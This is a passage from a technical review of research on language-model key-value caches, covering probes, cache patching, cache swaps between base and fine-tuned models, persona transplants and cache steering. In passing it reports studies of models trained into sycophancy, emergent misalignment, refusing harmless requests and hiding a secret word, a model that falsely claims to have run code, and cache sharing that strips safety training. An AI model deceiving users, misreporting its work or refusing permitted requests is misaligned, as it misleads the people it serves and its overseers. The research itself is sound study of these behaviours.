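Recomputing entries can work better than copying in clean ones. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, joined the caches of separately processed passages and repaired only the passage that contained the answer. In all seven combinations of model and dataset, recomputing that passage inside the joined cache preserved more correct answers than inserting its entries from a full prefill, by 13 to 38 percentage points. Four of the seven differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

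The recomputed entries still differed quite a lot from the clean ones, so closeness to the clean entries does not explain their advantage. Peng and colleagues suggest that a passage's entries work better when they fit the entries around them, because the question attends to all of them together. The clean entries came from a cache in which the earlier passages had different entries. Inserting the clean entries raised the share of correct answers by 11 points, and by 25 when those earlier entries were restored as well. The joined passages had also never attended to an outdated fact, so although they lacked information about one another, they held no old conclusion that recomputation could bring back.

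## Information that is stored but that the model does not use to answer

In the order-status experiments, models used conclusions stored in the entries of later tokens. But a cached entry can also contain information that the model doesn't use to answer, even when it has no other information to answer from. Finding such cases requires measuring both what the entry contains and what the unmodified model gets from it, and neither a probe nor a single patch measures both.

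### What probes and patches miss

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. One example is the network that read five-digit codes from the entries of reasoning summaries. As in that case, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing.

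A probe may also succeed because of its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore tests probes on control tasks, which are designed so that only the probe itself can learn them. Networks with random weights are another useful comparison. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal vectors at one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify the sentence from a later token. In an untrained version of the model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Attention had carried traces of the change forward, although the network had never learned to use them.

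A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models texts with instructions to put objects into boxes, take them out and move them. Probes at these instructions found only 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point in CodeLlama-13B, and 51% in Llama-3.1-70B. They take this as evidence that a model works out a box's contents only when it reaches the question. For this test, however, they probed only the last layer's output, which the model never converts into keys and values. Lower layers might have contained more information that later tokens could use.

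Patching an entry shows whether the answer depends on it, but not what it contains. If the model does not use the entry, the answer stays the same whatever is stored there. Patching only part of an entry can also make an effect look larger than it is, as in the image experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a similar case from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), in which patching a single direction in the output of a feed-forward layer lowered the margin between two answers by 46.7%, while patching the whole output changed it by only 8%.

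### Addresses and contents

Work on the box problems suggests that models store directions for finding an answer and look up the answer later. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave a model a text with a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, told it to swap the contents, and asked what Box R contains. Information about the boxes reached the answer through the swap instruction, but "sock" came directly from where the text had first mentioned it. They conclude that the model doesn't store the new arrangement and that, when asked about Box R, it selects Box S's original entry and retrieves "sock" from there.

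In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) call the information that identifies an entry its address, and the content to be fetched its payload. A later token holds a copy of the address, called the pointer, which lets attention find the entry. The researchers suggest that models learn to store addresses next to payloads because they process a text before they receive the question.

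Their experiments on Llama-3-70B distinguish a pointer, which indicates the answer's position, from a payload, which is the answer itself. The correct answer to a question about a story was "coffee". At the question's last token, they replaced the residual stream with one from a run on another story, where the answer was "tea". In layers 34 to 52, this made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the original story, because the copied state pointed to a position and the model retrieved the drink at that position in the original story. After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea", because by then the state contained the drink itself.

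### A frozen writer and a trained reader

In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) separated what an operation's cache entries contain from what the model gets from them. Their prompts state what is in each box ("Box F has the needle."), give one instruction ("Swap the contents of Box F and Box B.") and ask for the contents of a box. The instruction doesn't name any item, but its tokens could attend to the earlier lines during prefill, so their keys and values may contain information about the items.

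Wu and Shomali call the unmodified model the writer. It processes everything up to the question and fills the cache. The reader is the same network with a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) that is active only at the question and the answer. Attention masks prevent the reader from attending to any of the lines that state what the boxes contain. The reader can still attend to the swap instruction, whose cache entries are its only source of information about which item is in the box.

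Wu and Shomali then trained the adapter to give the right answer under these conditions. The frozen writer recomputed the cache at every training step, so training couldn't add anything to the cache and could change only how the reader used the existing entries. As a control, they trained a second set of adapters on the same examples in the same order, but left all the lines visible. They tested every reader with the lines hidden, on 32 sets of items and three training seeds. The table gives the range of accuracy over the seeds and the two boxes in each swap.

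| Model | Untrained | Trained with the lines visible | Trained with the lines hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.78–1.00 |

The swap instruction's entries therefore contain enough information to identify the item, but the unmodified models almost never use it to answer. The control shows that training on the task isn't enough to change this. A reader that can see the lines during training can copy the item from them, so it does not have to learn to use another source.

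The entries still have some effect on the untrained models. Wu and Shomali replaced the instruction's entries with those from a donor prompt with different items. In Llama-3.2-1B, this moved the scores towards the donor's answer in all 32 sets, but the model gave that answer in only one. In Mistral-7B, the shift was more than seven times as large but changed only three answers.

### Redirecting a read

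Wu and Shomali used short programs to find out what the untrained model does use the entries for. In these programs, an operation can read one variable and write another. The recipient program sets a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, then runs a = b + 1, and the model has to give the value of a, which is 19. The donor program has the same four starting values but runs a = c + 1. Wu and Shomali copied the entries of the donor's operation line into the recipient's cache at all layers and left every line visible. The recipient's text still contained a = b + 1.

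After the transplant, untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered 21, which is c plus one, in 64.2% of 120 such cases, compared with 0.8% without it. The model could have taken the 20 from the donor's entries or from the visible line c = 20, but it never answered 21 when Wu and Shomali hid that line. The transplanted entries had therefore directed the model to the line for c, where it got the number. Wu and Shomali call this routing. It also occurs in untrained Mistral-7B, where the transplant raised the share of redirected answers by 70 percentage points. Training with hidden lines didn't remove it, since the same transplant raised that share by 63 to 94 points in the three trained Llama readers.

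### Recovering the value itself

The other transplant tests whether the entries also supply the number. The donor now has the same operation, a = b + 1, but with b = 22 instead of 18. Wu and Shomali hid all four lines that set values, leaving only the operation visible to the reader. If the reader answers 23, the donor's value must have come from the transplanted entries. The three trained readers gave this answer in 46.7%, 50.0% and 50.8% of cases. With the recipient's own entries, or with those of a donor whose values were all different, they did so in at most 5.0% of cases. The untrained model answered 23 in 11.7% of cases.

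The untrained model doesn't use the stored value even when it needs it to answer. When Wu and Shomali hid only the line for b, the model's accuracy on a = b + 1 dropped from 93.3% to zero.

When the lines are visible, the trained readers can use the stored value to find a line that contains it. Suppose the recipient has b = 18 and c = 22, and the transplanted entries come from a program with b = 22. Both programs run a = b + 1, so the name points to b in either case. The trained readers answered 23 in 30% to 51% of cases, mostly by using the stored 22 to find a visible line containing 22. Hiding c = 22 lowered this rate by 22 to 38 points, while hiding b = 18 raised it by 30 to 42 points.

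Wu and Shomali's conclusion from this, that the entries identify a line by its value and not by its name, is too general. The untrained model answered 23 in only 2.5% of these cases, and in the trained Mistral readers, hiding the matching line lowered the figure by at most 12 points. The untrained model finds the line mostly by name and position. In a separate test on untrained Llama-3.1-8B, the donor's variable name alone redirected 41% of answers and its line position 32%, but its value only 13%.

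### One token in the middle layers

Nearly all of this information is in the cache entries of one token, the name of the variable that the operation reads, such as the "b" in a = b + 1. Copying only that token's keys and values from the donor let the trained readers recover the donor's value as often as copying the whole line did. Copying the rest of the line instead had no effect. In Llama, which has 32 layers, layers 12 to 15 mattered most and layers 8 to 11 contributed a little. In Mistral-7B, the information was in layers 14 to 17.

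Wu and Shomali also replaced the entries for "b" with those from a prompt whose operation names a variable that has no value, as in a = e + 1. With all the value lines hidden, this lowered the trained readers' accuracy on their own problems from about 45–54% to 6–12%. Setting the entries to zero had a similar effect, but overwriting the entries for "a", the variable that the operation assigns, had no effect.

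The untrained model relies on the same token to find the right line. Overwriting the token's entries in layers 12 to 15 lowered the model's accuracy from 99% to about 24%, although every line was visible. About half of the answers were then one more than the old value of a, as if the program had run a = a + 1. Training thus gave the reader a new use for entries that the model already relied on. The transplants copied keys and values together, so they don't show whether the address is in the key and the number in the value.

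### Does the reader reveal the value or compute it?

The entries for "b" contain 22 but not the final answer, 23, which the reader computes by adding 1 when the question arrives. When Wu and Shomali transplanted only that token's entries and asked for b instead of a, the trained readers answered 22 about as often as they had answered 23 when asked for a.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines language models that describe another model's activations in words. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a trained reader of Llama's activations averaged 0.64, the same as a plain Llama given only the input text. The reader could have reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from its own knowledge. Wu and Shomali's design avoids this weakness because general knowledge can't supply an arbitrary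 value such as b = 22, and their reader has no access to the line that sets it.

It is harder to tell what form the stored number has. The entries might contain it in a form that the model's normal operations could almost use, or only as a faint trace that the adapter learned to decode. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that a decoding map of unlimited complexity can match practically any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, this worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights.

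Some of Wu and Shomali's results are evidence against the idea that the adapter simply computes whatever its training rewards. They also trained readers to report variables that the operation doesn't involve. For a = b + 1, the readers learned to recover a and b but stayed at chance on the other two variables. Wu and Shomali chose this comparison after the measure they had fixed in advance showed no effect, because that measure required a difference in a variable that the operation doesn't involve. In a swap task, training only the adapter's query and key weights worked about as well as training all its weights. This makes it plausible that much of the training changes which entries the question attends to, but Wu and Shomali note that the test can't distinguish a redirected read from a new computation.

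The readers' failure on unmentioned variables is weaker evidence that those values are absent, because a reader can fail to report information that is present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide a secret word, then trained other models to read their activations. Readers trained on a model with a given secret word recovered that word in 35% of cases. Readers trained on models with other words recovered it in 71%, and a reader trained on the original model in 94%. The word was often still detectable inside the reader that failed to report it.

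Wu and Shomali acknowledge that they didn't vary the adapter's capacity. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained only a random fraction of an adapter's weights and compared the result with training all of them. One Qwen model was already known to sometimes claim it had run code when it hadn't. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adapter's weights produced 64% of the effect of training them all. For two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have, the figure was zero. Training all the weights produced all three behaviours, so it didn't distinguish the known one from the other two. If a very small adapter could recover the stored values, that would support the view that they are nearly ready for use.

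### Where the reader fails

The trained readers work only within a narrow range. Those trained on values from 10 to 25 recovered values from 30 to 45 in at most 17% of cases. They had trouble producing unfamiliar answers. Two readers scored 71% and 86% when the answer was familiar but other values in the program were not, and 4% and 5% when only the answer was unfamiliar. Training on values from 10 to 99 raised accuracy on values from 30 to 45 to 36–47%, but accuracy on values from 200 to 299 stayed below 3%. The readers seem more like decoders for the answers seen in training than general tools for looking up whatever an entry contains. A reader trained on three kinds of box operation also failed on all 256 questions about a fourth.

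The training also lowered accuracy when nothing was hidden. The readers lost 2 to 17 points on new programs, and a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 97% to between 46% and 89%. However, when the Llama model saw neither the question nor the last line of the solution, it could find the final number in 21% to 23% of cases, up from 2%.

The gap between stored and used information also depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.1-8B without extra training scored 59.9% when the questions were hidden and only the answer options were visible, close to its 63.8% with everything visible. It scored 29.9% when the cache came from a prompt with a different question. The options' entries had stored information about the question, and the unmodified model used it. Ikeda and colleagues similarly found that an unmodified model repeated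 surnames from later entries after the original text was gone.

Models can also fail to use stored information that they need for a calculation. In *Reading Between the Dots*, DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, while it processed a row of dots. When the model got the sum wrong, the experimenters could still decode both numbers at the dots but not their sum, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to combine them.

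### What this means for self-report

A model's report about its own state is an answer like any other, so finding a state in the cache doesn't show that the model can report it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found this using a direction in the residual stream that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of similar states. He added the direction while a model processed a task and wrote its answer, then switched it off and asked the model whether anything had changed. The direction could then affect the report only through the earlier tokens' cache entries and the altered text.

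In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models never named pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when given only the altered text without the injection. Yet a probe at the point of the report distinguished injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly, and a trained adapter named the right state in every test on new tasks. Keeping the direction active during the question hardly helped at a comparable strength, so the problem wasn't only access to earlier cache entries.

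The gap also occurs without any injection. *Structured but Silent* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify queries by the capabilities they require. In 29.6% of cases, probes on its hidden states got all three labels right but the model's answer did not. The reverse happened in 3.6% of cases.

However, a model's failure to report a change in one set-up doesn't prove that it can't report such changes in general. In the nine-sentence test by Rubin and colleagues, a probe identified the altered sentence in 98.3% of cases early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, while the model itself answered at chance. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly in 89.6% of cases when the change was made in the first layer, but in only 37.7% when a change of the same relative strength was made in layer 6.

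A model trained to report its states may learn to rely on something that only correlates with the state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this by training on states that the experimenters have changed directly. Ferrara's adapter also learned from direct changes, and the text was the same in every condition, so the adapter could not have inferred the injected state from the words.

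## Exchanging caches between fine-tuned models and between personas

Wu and Shomali had one version of a network fill the cache and a retrained version answer from it. The same setup can show how fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, changes behaviour. Suppose a model learns to answer every English question in German. It uses its new weights both to process the question and to generate the answer. The new weights might change the question's cache entries so much that even the old weights would continue in German, or they might leave those entries mostly unchanged and make German words more likely only during generation.

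An experimenter can run the same text through a base model and its fine-tuned version and exchange their caches. Because the two models have the same layers, every entry has a counterpart at the same position, and any difference between the caches comes from the fine-tuning. Loos and Eberle put the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model to test sufficiency, and the base model's cache into the fine-tuned model to test necessity.

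### Twelve behaviours and three amounts of cache

Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks, using a separate low-rank adapter for each task. Four tasks taught conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step even when the prompt asks for only a number. Four taught dispositions. One was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claims. The other three were cases of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one narrow area (medicine, finance or extreme sports) makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The last four taught skills: converting shipping records to JSON, parsing English requests into labelled trees, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and of Hungarian words.

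They exchanged three amounts of cache: the entries for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer. In the third case, the recipient still generated every word, but the donor also processed each one, and the donor's entries replaced the recipient's before the recipient generated the next word. Each reported rate comes from 860 to 3,000 answers.

Exchanging more of the cache generally had a larger effect. The conventions transferred readily to the base model, and the dispositions transferred substantially once the swap included the last prompt token. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's entries for both prompt and answer. Most conventions and dispositions disappeared when the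 fine-tuned model used the base model's cache.

The skills mostly stayed with the weights. Loos and Eberle classify the behaviours by the results of the two tests:

| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its cache is enough for the base model** | In the cache: German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning in Qwen | Cache and weights each suffice: step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
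| **Its cache is not enough** | Both needed: misalignment in Qwen, without the last prompt token's entry | In the weights: JSON, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

Some of these placements are approximate. Lower-case writing in Qwen2.5 transferred only about halfway in either direction, reaching roughly 48% in the base model, and pronunciation transferred partly. Llama's base version already reasoned step by step fairly often, which helps explain why that behavior persisted after both swaps.

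In the case that needs both cache and weights, the fine-tuned weights didn't produce misaligned answers without the fine-tuned cache entries for the earlier prompt tokens, and the base model didn't produce them with those entries alone. Misalignment did transfer to the base model when just one more entry, the last prompt token's, also came from the fine-tuned model. That entry seems to depend on both the fine-tuned weights and the entries they produced for the earlier tokens.

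A likely reason for the split between conventions and skills is that the base model can already write German or refuse a request. Ordinary instructions in the prompt produce all four conventions, so the altered entries only need to have the same effect as an instruction. The JSON task, by contrast, uses key names and codes that appear only in the training data, and the parsing task has 117 types of request and 77 labels. The base model would have to get all of this from the cache. Loos and Eberle point out that other researchers have trained caches that do carry new reasoning skills. Their own result therefore applies to what ordinary fine-tuning stores in the cache, not to what a cache could hold.

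A swap that damages the model can look like one that removes a skill. When the fine-tuned models parsed requests using the base model's cache entries for both prompt and answer, 17% of Qwen2.5's outputs, 34% of Llama's and 41% of Qwen3.5's ended in loops of repeated labels or closing brackets. The base model had never learned this notation, so its entries may not have recorded how much of the parse tree was already written. The failures therefore don't show that the skill was in the cache. Loops were otherwise rare. A language model also graded the coherence of answers in the conventions and sycophancy experiments, and the averages were 97 to 99 out of 100 with or without a swap.

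### The tokens that carry the behaviour

To find out which entries mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time. They fed the recipient a fixed answer from the donor and compared its next-word probabilities with those of both unpatched models. If $D_B$ is the average distance from the base model's probabilities and $D_F$ the average distance from the fine-tuned model's, the score is

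$$s=\frac{D_B}{D_B+D_F}.$$

The score is 0 when the recipient's predictions match the base model's and 1 when they match the fine-tuned model's. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As with the margins used in other swaps, damage can look like transfer on this score. For example, a recipient at distance 1 from the base model and 3 from the fine-tuned one scores 0.25. If a swap only spoils its predictions, leaving it at distance 10 from both, the score rises to 0.5.

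In Qwen2.5, the score for several behaviours jumped during the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. It jumped at the pieces of the name "Qwen", at the comma after it, and at some tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the speakers' turns. The score rose little over the user's question, then rose again at the template tokens after it, especially the last one. This second rise was largest for the dispositions.

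These influential tokens were the same in every training example, so training could reduce its error by changing the cache entries at a few fixed positions, whatever the question was. Qwen3.5 fits this pattern, although it has no system prompt. For conventions and dispositions, inserting the fine-tuned cache up to the end of the question gave scores of only 0.02 to 0.17, and including the nine template tokens that followed produced nearly all of the shift. This result locates the change less precisely, however, because most of Qwen3.5's layers are recurrent, and exchanging their state after the template also brings in whatever that state had accumulated from earlier tokens.

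Loos and Eberle also describe an earlier study in which Zhao, Wu and others tested what they call the piggyback hypothesis, that misalignment learned from narrow examples reaches unrelated questions through cache entries that all conversations share. Giving misaligned models the base model's entries for everything before the user's question restored alignment. The same swap made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again. Keeping the keys and values of template tokens close to the base model's during training also reduced the unwanted spread. The study's swaps tested only whether the shared entries are necessary for the trained behavior. Loos and Eberle's swaps in the opposite direction add evidence that such entries can be sufficient to produce it.

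If the shared tokens carry a behaviour to new conversations, behaviours that spread widely should depend on them more than those confined to one system prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this by training models to do things such as mention goblins under 15 system prompts. Behaviours trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to other prompts, but those trained under some more distinctive prompts hardly did. During prefill, they restored the untrained model's residual stream, one layer at a time, either at the system prompt and the marker opening the user's turn or at the marker opening the model's turn.

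Restoring the system prompt removed more of the narrow behaviours, and restoring the marker before the answer removed more of the broad ones, with the largest effects in the middle layers. The difference between narrow and broad behaviours would be expected if training writes a behaviour into whichever tokens are available, since the marker occurs in every conversation and a particular system prompt does not. The result is weaker evidence about the cache, because edits to the residual stream spread to later cache entries, and an edit at the last marker token affects the first answer word without going through the cache.

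### Learning rate and training method

Whether the fine-tuned model needs its own cache to keep its trained behaviour depends on how much training changed its weights. The main experiments used a learning rate (which scales each weight update) of $10^{-5}$. At that rate, replacing the cache entries for all but the last prompt token with the base model's made the Qwen2.5 model trained to answer in German answer in English again. When Loos and Eberle trained it at $10^{-4}$, 64% of its answers stayed German after the same swap, and at $2\times10^{-4}$, 86% did. At all these learning rates, the fine-tuned cache still made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. Stronger training thus made the weights a second source of the behaviour, alongside the cache.

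Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights instead of a small adapter, produced the same change at learning rates about eight times lower. At $10^{-5}$, German survived the swap in 60% to 62% of the fully trained model's answers and in none of the adapter-trained model's. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it survived in 97% of the fully trained model's answers, and that model's cache now produced German in the base model only 21% of the time, so the behaviour had moved mostly into generation. Adapter size also mattered, but only at a higher learning rate. At $5\times10^{-5}$, German survived the swap in 10% to 17% of answers with the smallest adapters and in 65% with the largest.

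Whether the cache carries a behaviour such as German or refusal therefore depends on the particular trained model, not on the behaviour itself. Swapping caches had a less clear effect on misalignment. In the fully trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama, replacing the prompt's entries with the base model's reduced misalignment from 5–8% to at most 2%, but inserting the fine-tuned prompt entries into the base model produced at most 1%. Misalignment in these models seemed to require both the altered entries and the new weights. The JSON and parsing skills stayed in the weights, since even with adapters trained at $10^{-4}$, the fine-tuned cache never enabled the base model to do those tasks.

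### Running one model on another's cache

These results matter to engineers because several fine-tuned models that answer questions about the same document could share a single cache. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B. The base model processed all but the last token of each prompt, and a fine-tuned version continued from the resulting cache.

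On 500 school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model scored 54.4% with its own cache and 49.8% with the base model's. The base model alone scored 8.4%, so the swap kept about 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. This share is probably an overestimate, because the base model always hit the 160-token limit and might have scored higher with a longer one. For a model from a second training run, the swap lowered the score by only 0.8 points. On questions about documents of roughly 2,000 tokens, the swap lowered the score from 69.4 to 62.8. The base model scored 42.7, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. Both results support the view that skills mostly depend on the weights used during generation, though the loss on long documents suggests that the fine-tuned model also processes the text somewhat better.

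Accuracy can also change for reasons largely unrelated to where a skill is located. Zhou and colleagues exchanged caches between related models and asked 240 questions about facts that had been updated. Qwen3-8B fell from 84.2% to 76.2% with its base version's cache, although its first word was the same. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 72.5% to 82.9% with the cache of an earlier release, Qwen3.6-27B. The gain disappeared when the researchers hid the outdated records, so the older model's cache probably helped by making those records less distracting.

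A shared cache could remove misalignment from a fine-tuned model, as in the swaps above, but it could also remove safety training. Loos and Eberle cite work by Lin and others in which instruction-tuned models used the caches of their untuned base versions. Most of the models became more harmful, and swapping the values had more effect than swapping the keys. An operator who serves a model from another model's cache would need to retest the model's refusals as well as its accuracy.

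### Moving a persona's cache

A system prompt can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Sun and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two personas: Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse with 30 years' experience, and Priya, an anxious recent graduate of a coding course. They recorded the cache at each step as the model, playing Priya, answered "My sourdough starter died. What did I do wrong?" They then ran the model with the nurse's system prompt and overwrote its cache with Priya's entries, step by step, as it generated its own answer.

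The evidence comes from this one question and this one pair of personas, chosen because they were unusually far apart in the model's internal states. Each condition has ten answers of at most 50 tokens. To score the persona, Sun and colleagues counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". They also measured the share of distinct words in each answer, which falls with repetition, and how far the hidden state at layer 28 had moved from the nurse towards Priya.

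| Change to the nurse's cache | Priya phrases per 100 words | Share of distinct words | Layer 28: nearer to Priya if positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's entries, all layers | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 |
| Priya's entries, layers 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.38 |
| Priya's entries, layers 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 |
| Priya's entries, layers 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 |
| Own entries in random order | 0.3 | 0.88 | −1.33 |
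| Own entries shifted by one place | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.52 |

Replacing the middle layers gave the best combination of Priya's phrases and varied text. Replacing four of them at a time produced from 0.5 phrases per 100 words (layers 9–12) to 6.2 (layers 17–20). Mixing the two caches equally across all twelve middle layers produced only 3.2, about a fifth of the effect of full replacement. In a longer test of 150 tokens, with three answers, the middle-layer swap produced Priya's phrases at nearly the same rate as an ordinary Priya run (11.9 versus 11.7).

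Replacing every layer produced more of Priya's phrases than her ordinary answers contained. The rate in her ordinary answers was highest at the start, at 17.5 per 100 words. Part of the excess comes from the counting method, because some of the answers with replaced layers got stuck repeating "three months", which is one of the phrases counted.

The shuffled and shifted caches provide little evidence about whether personas transfer, because they contained none of Priya's entries. Shuffling and shifting may not even have changed the computation. Stored keys already include their rotation, and attention's weighted sum is the same in any order, so if every key moves together with its value, rearranging the cache has no effect apart from rounding. The answers did stay fluent and on topic. A proper test of position would insert Priya's entries with their keys rotated for the wrong positions.

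### Similar internal states, different text

Sun and colleagues stress that a run's cache could closely resemble Priya's without the run producing good Priya text. They score stored values by their cosine similarity to Priya's values minus their cosine similarity to the nurse's. When they replaced the values in the early, middle or late layers, the score in the replaced layers was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.84 respectively. But the replacement values are copies of Priya's, so their similarity to hers is exactly 1 by construction. The score confirms that the copying worked and shows how much the two personas' values differ, but it doesn't measure what the rest of the network does with the copies.

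The measure at layer 28 is more informative because the network computes that state after the swap. Its value was almost equal for full, middle-layer and late-layer replacement, but the share of distinct words ranged from 0.39 to 0.77. The measure uses only ten directions, chosen to separate 30 personas, so two states can agree in those directions and still differ in others that determine whether the model repeats itself.

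Similarity between caches can be misleading even when it is measured over every direction. In *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B passages with the answer to a question blanked out. With its own cache, the model still answered 18% of 200 questions. Adding random noise reduced this to 0.5%, although the cache's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.995. Using entries from the complete passage raised it to 44.5%, with a slightly lower similarity of 0.9949. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to competition in the softmax, where a small change in the keys can shift most of the weight to a different token, while a larger change may leave it on the same one. They tested one small model on one kind of recall, which may be especially sensitive to such changes.

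Sun and colleagues leave the cause of the repetition open. One possible explanation is that, in the full swap, the cache contains entries for the words Priya chose, not for those the recipient has just written. The model can't attend to its own answer, except for the newest word, so it may start the same phrase again. This can't be the full explanation, because the late-layer swap left most layers with the recipient's own entries and its text was the most repetitive.

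### The donor's own words

The mismatch between the two answers also makes it unclear what the swap transferred. Priya's recorded cache includes the entries for her answer, including every "um" and "I'm so sorry". The nurse's run could have picked up her style from those words, as if someone had pasted half of her answer into the prompt. Transplanting the full recording therefore can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the text it produced. Loos and Eberle avoid this problem even when they swap the answer's entries, because their donor processes the words the recipient has chosen.

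Sun and colleagues used a similar arrangement as a control. They kept two caches for the same answer, one computed under the nurse's system prompt and the other under Priya's. At each step they copied the entries computed under Priya's prompt into the nurse's run. The next table compares this control with the main experiment, using the stricter rule for both, which counts short markers only when they are whole words.

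| Layers replaced | Priya phrases, her own answer in the cache | Priya phrases, shared answer | Layer 28, her own answer | Layer 28, shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.8 | 3.3 | +3.96 | +2.83 |
| 1–8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 10.7 | +3.83 | +3.60 |
| 21–31 | 10.3 | 9.2 | +4.09 | +2.42 |

The internal shift towards Priya survived, especially when the middle layers were replaced, so imported words can't be its only cause. The generated text is weaker evidence of a shift, because with all layers replaced, Priya's phrases fell by about 85% and the answers remained repetitive. The size of that drop is puzzling, since a full swap should make the run continue as Priya's would, and ordinary Priya text contains far more of these phrases. Either some of the nurse's entries remained, perhaps those of the system prompt, or the procedure had a side effect, such as a mismatch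 in positions between the two prompts.

The control gives the donor and the recipient the same words, but those words can still affect the result because the model generated the shared answer while the swap was active. If an early exchange of entries led it to write "um", both caches then contained that "um", which could shift later states towards Priya without further influence from her system prompt. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that imported text doesn't explain the whole shift. Feeding both runs the same neutral answer, written in advance, would remove this effect too.

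Many of the phrases counted as Priya's markers are hesitations, so a model that is struggling to produce fluent text can score as more like her. Neither version of the experiment addresses this problem. Sun and colleagues planned a further test with a fluent and distinctive persona, but stopped before collecting ratings because simple features such as length were enough to tell their sample texts apart. They therefore treat the internal shift as their main result and don't claim to have shown control over the persona.

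## Steering a model with one change to its cache

Cache steering needs only a fixed vector, whereas a persona transplant copies a whole run's entries into a cache. The experimenter computes the vector in advance and adds it to stored keys or values once, after prefill. Belitsky and colleagues used cache steering mainly to make small models write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Computing and adding the vector

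The vector comes from pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples and end with the same unsolved question. In the positive prompt, each example includes step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the negative prompt, each example has only the answer. The experimenters run the model on both prompts and record the key and value of the last token at every layer. This token usually belongs to the chat template, such as the newline that opens the model's turn, so it is the same in every prompt. They then average the differences over $N$ pairs, typically 100 to 400. For layer $\ell$,

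$$S^K_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(k^+_{i,\ell}-k^-_{i,\ell}\right),\qquad S^V_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v^+_{i,\ell}-v^-_{i,\ell}\right).$$

Averaging should cancel what is specific to individual questions and keep what the reasoning examples have in common, including anything that merely correlates with reasoning. For example, the positive prompts are longer, so their last tokens come later and their stored keys normally have a different rotation, which mixes position into $S^K$.

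To steer the model on a new question, the experimenters prefill the prompt and change the entry of its last token at every layer, with separate strengths for keys and values:

$$k^*_\ell=k_\ell+c_K\,S^K_\ell,\qquad v^*_\ell=v_\ell+c_V\,S^V_\ell .$$

A model normally predicts the first word of its answer in the same pass that writes the last prompt token's cache entry, so an edit after that pass comes too late to affect the first word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline, which attends to the edited entry, and the model predicts the first word from there. Generation then continues as usual, at about 10 milliseconds per token, the same speed as without steering. Activation steering, which here adds a vector to the residual stream at every generated token, took about 15 milliseconds per token.

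In nearly all the settings used for the main results, $c_K$ was zero and $c_V$ was between 1 and 10. The method can change both keys and values, but most of the evidence for it comes from changing values alone.

### Gains and failures

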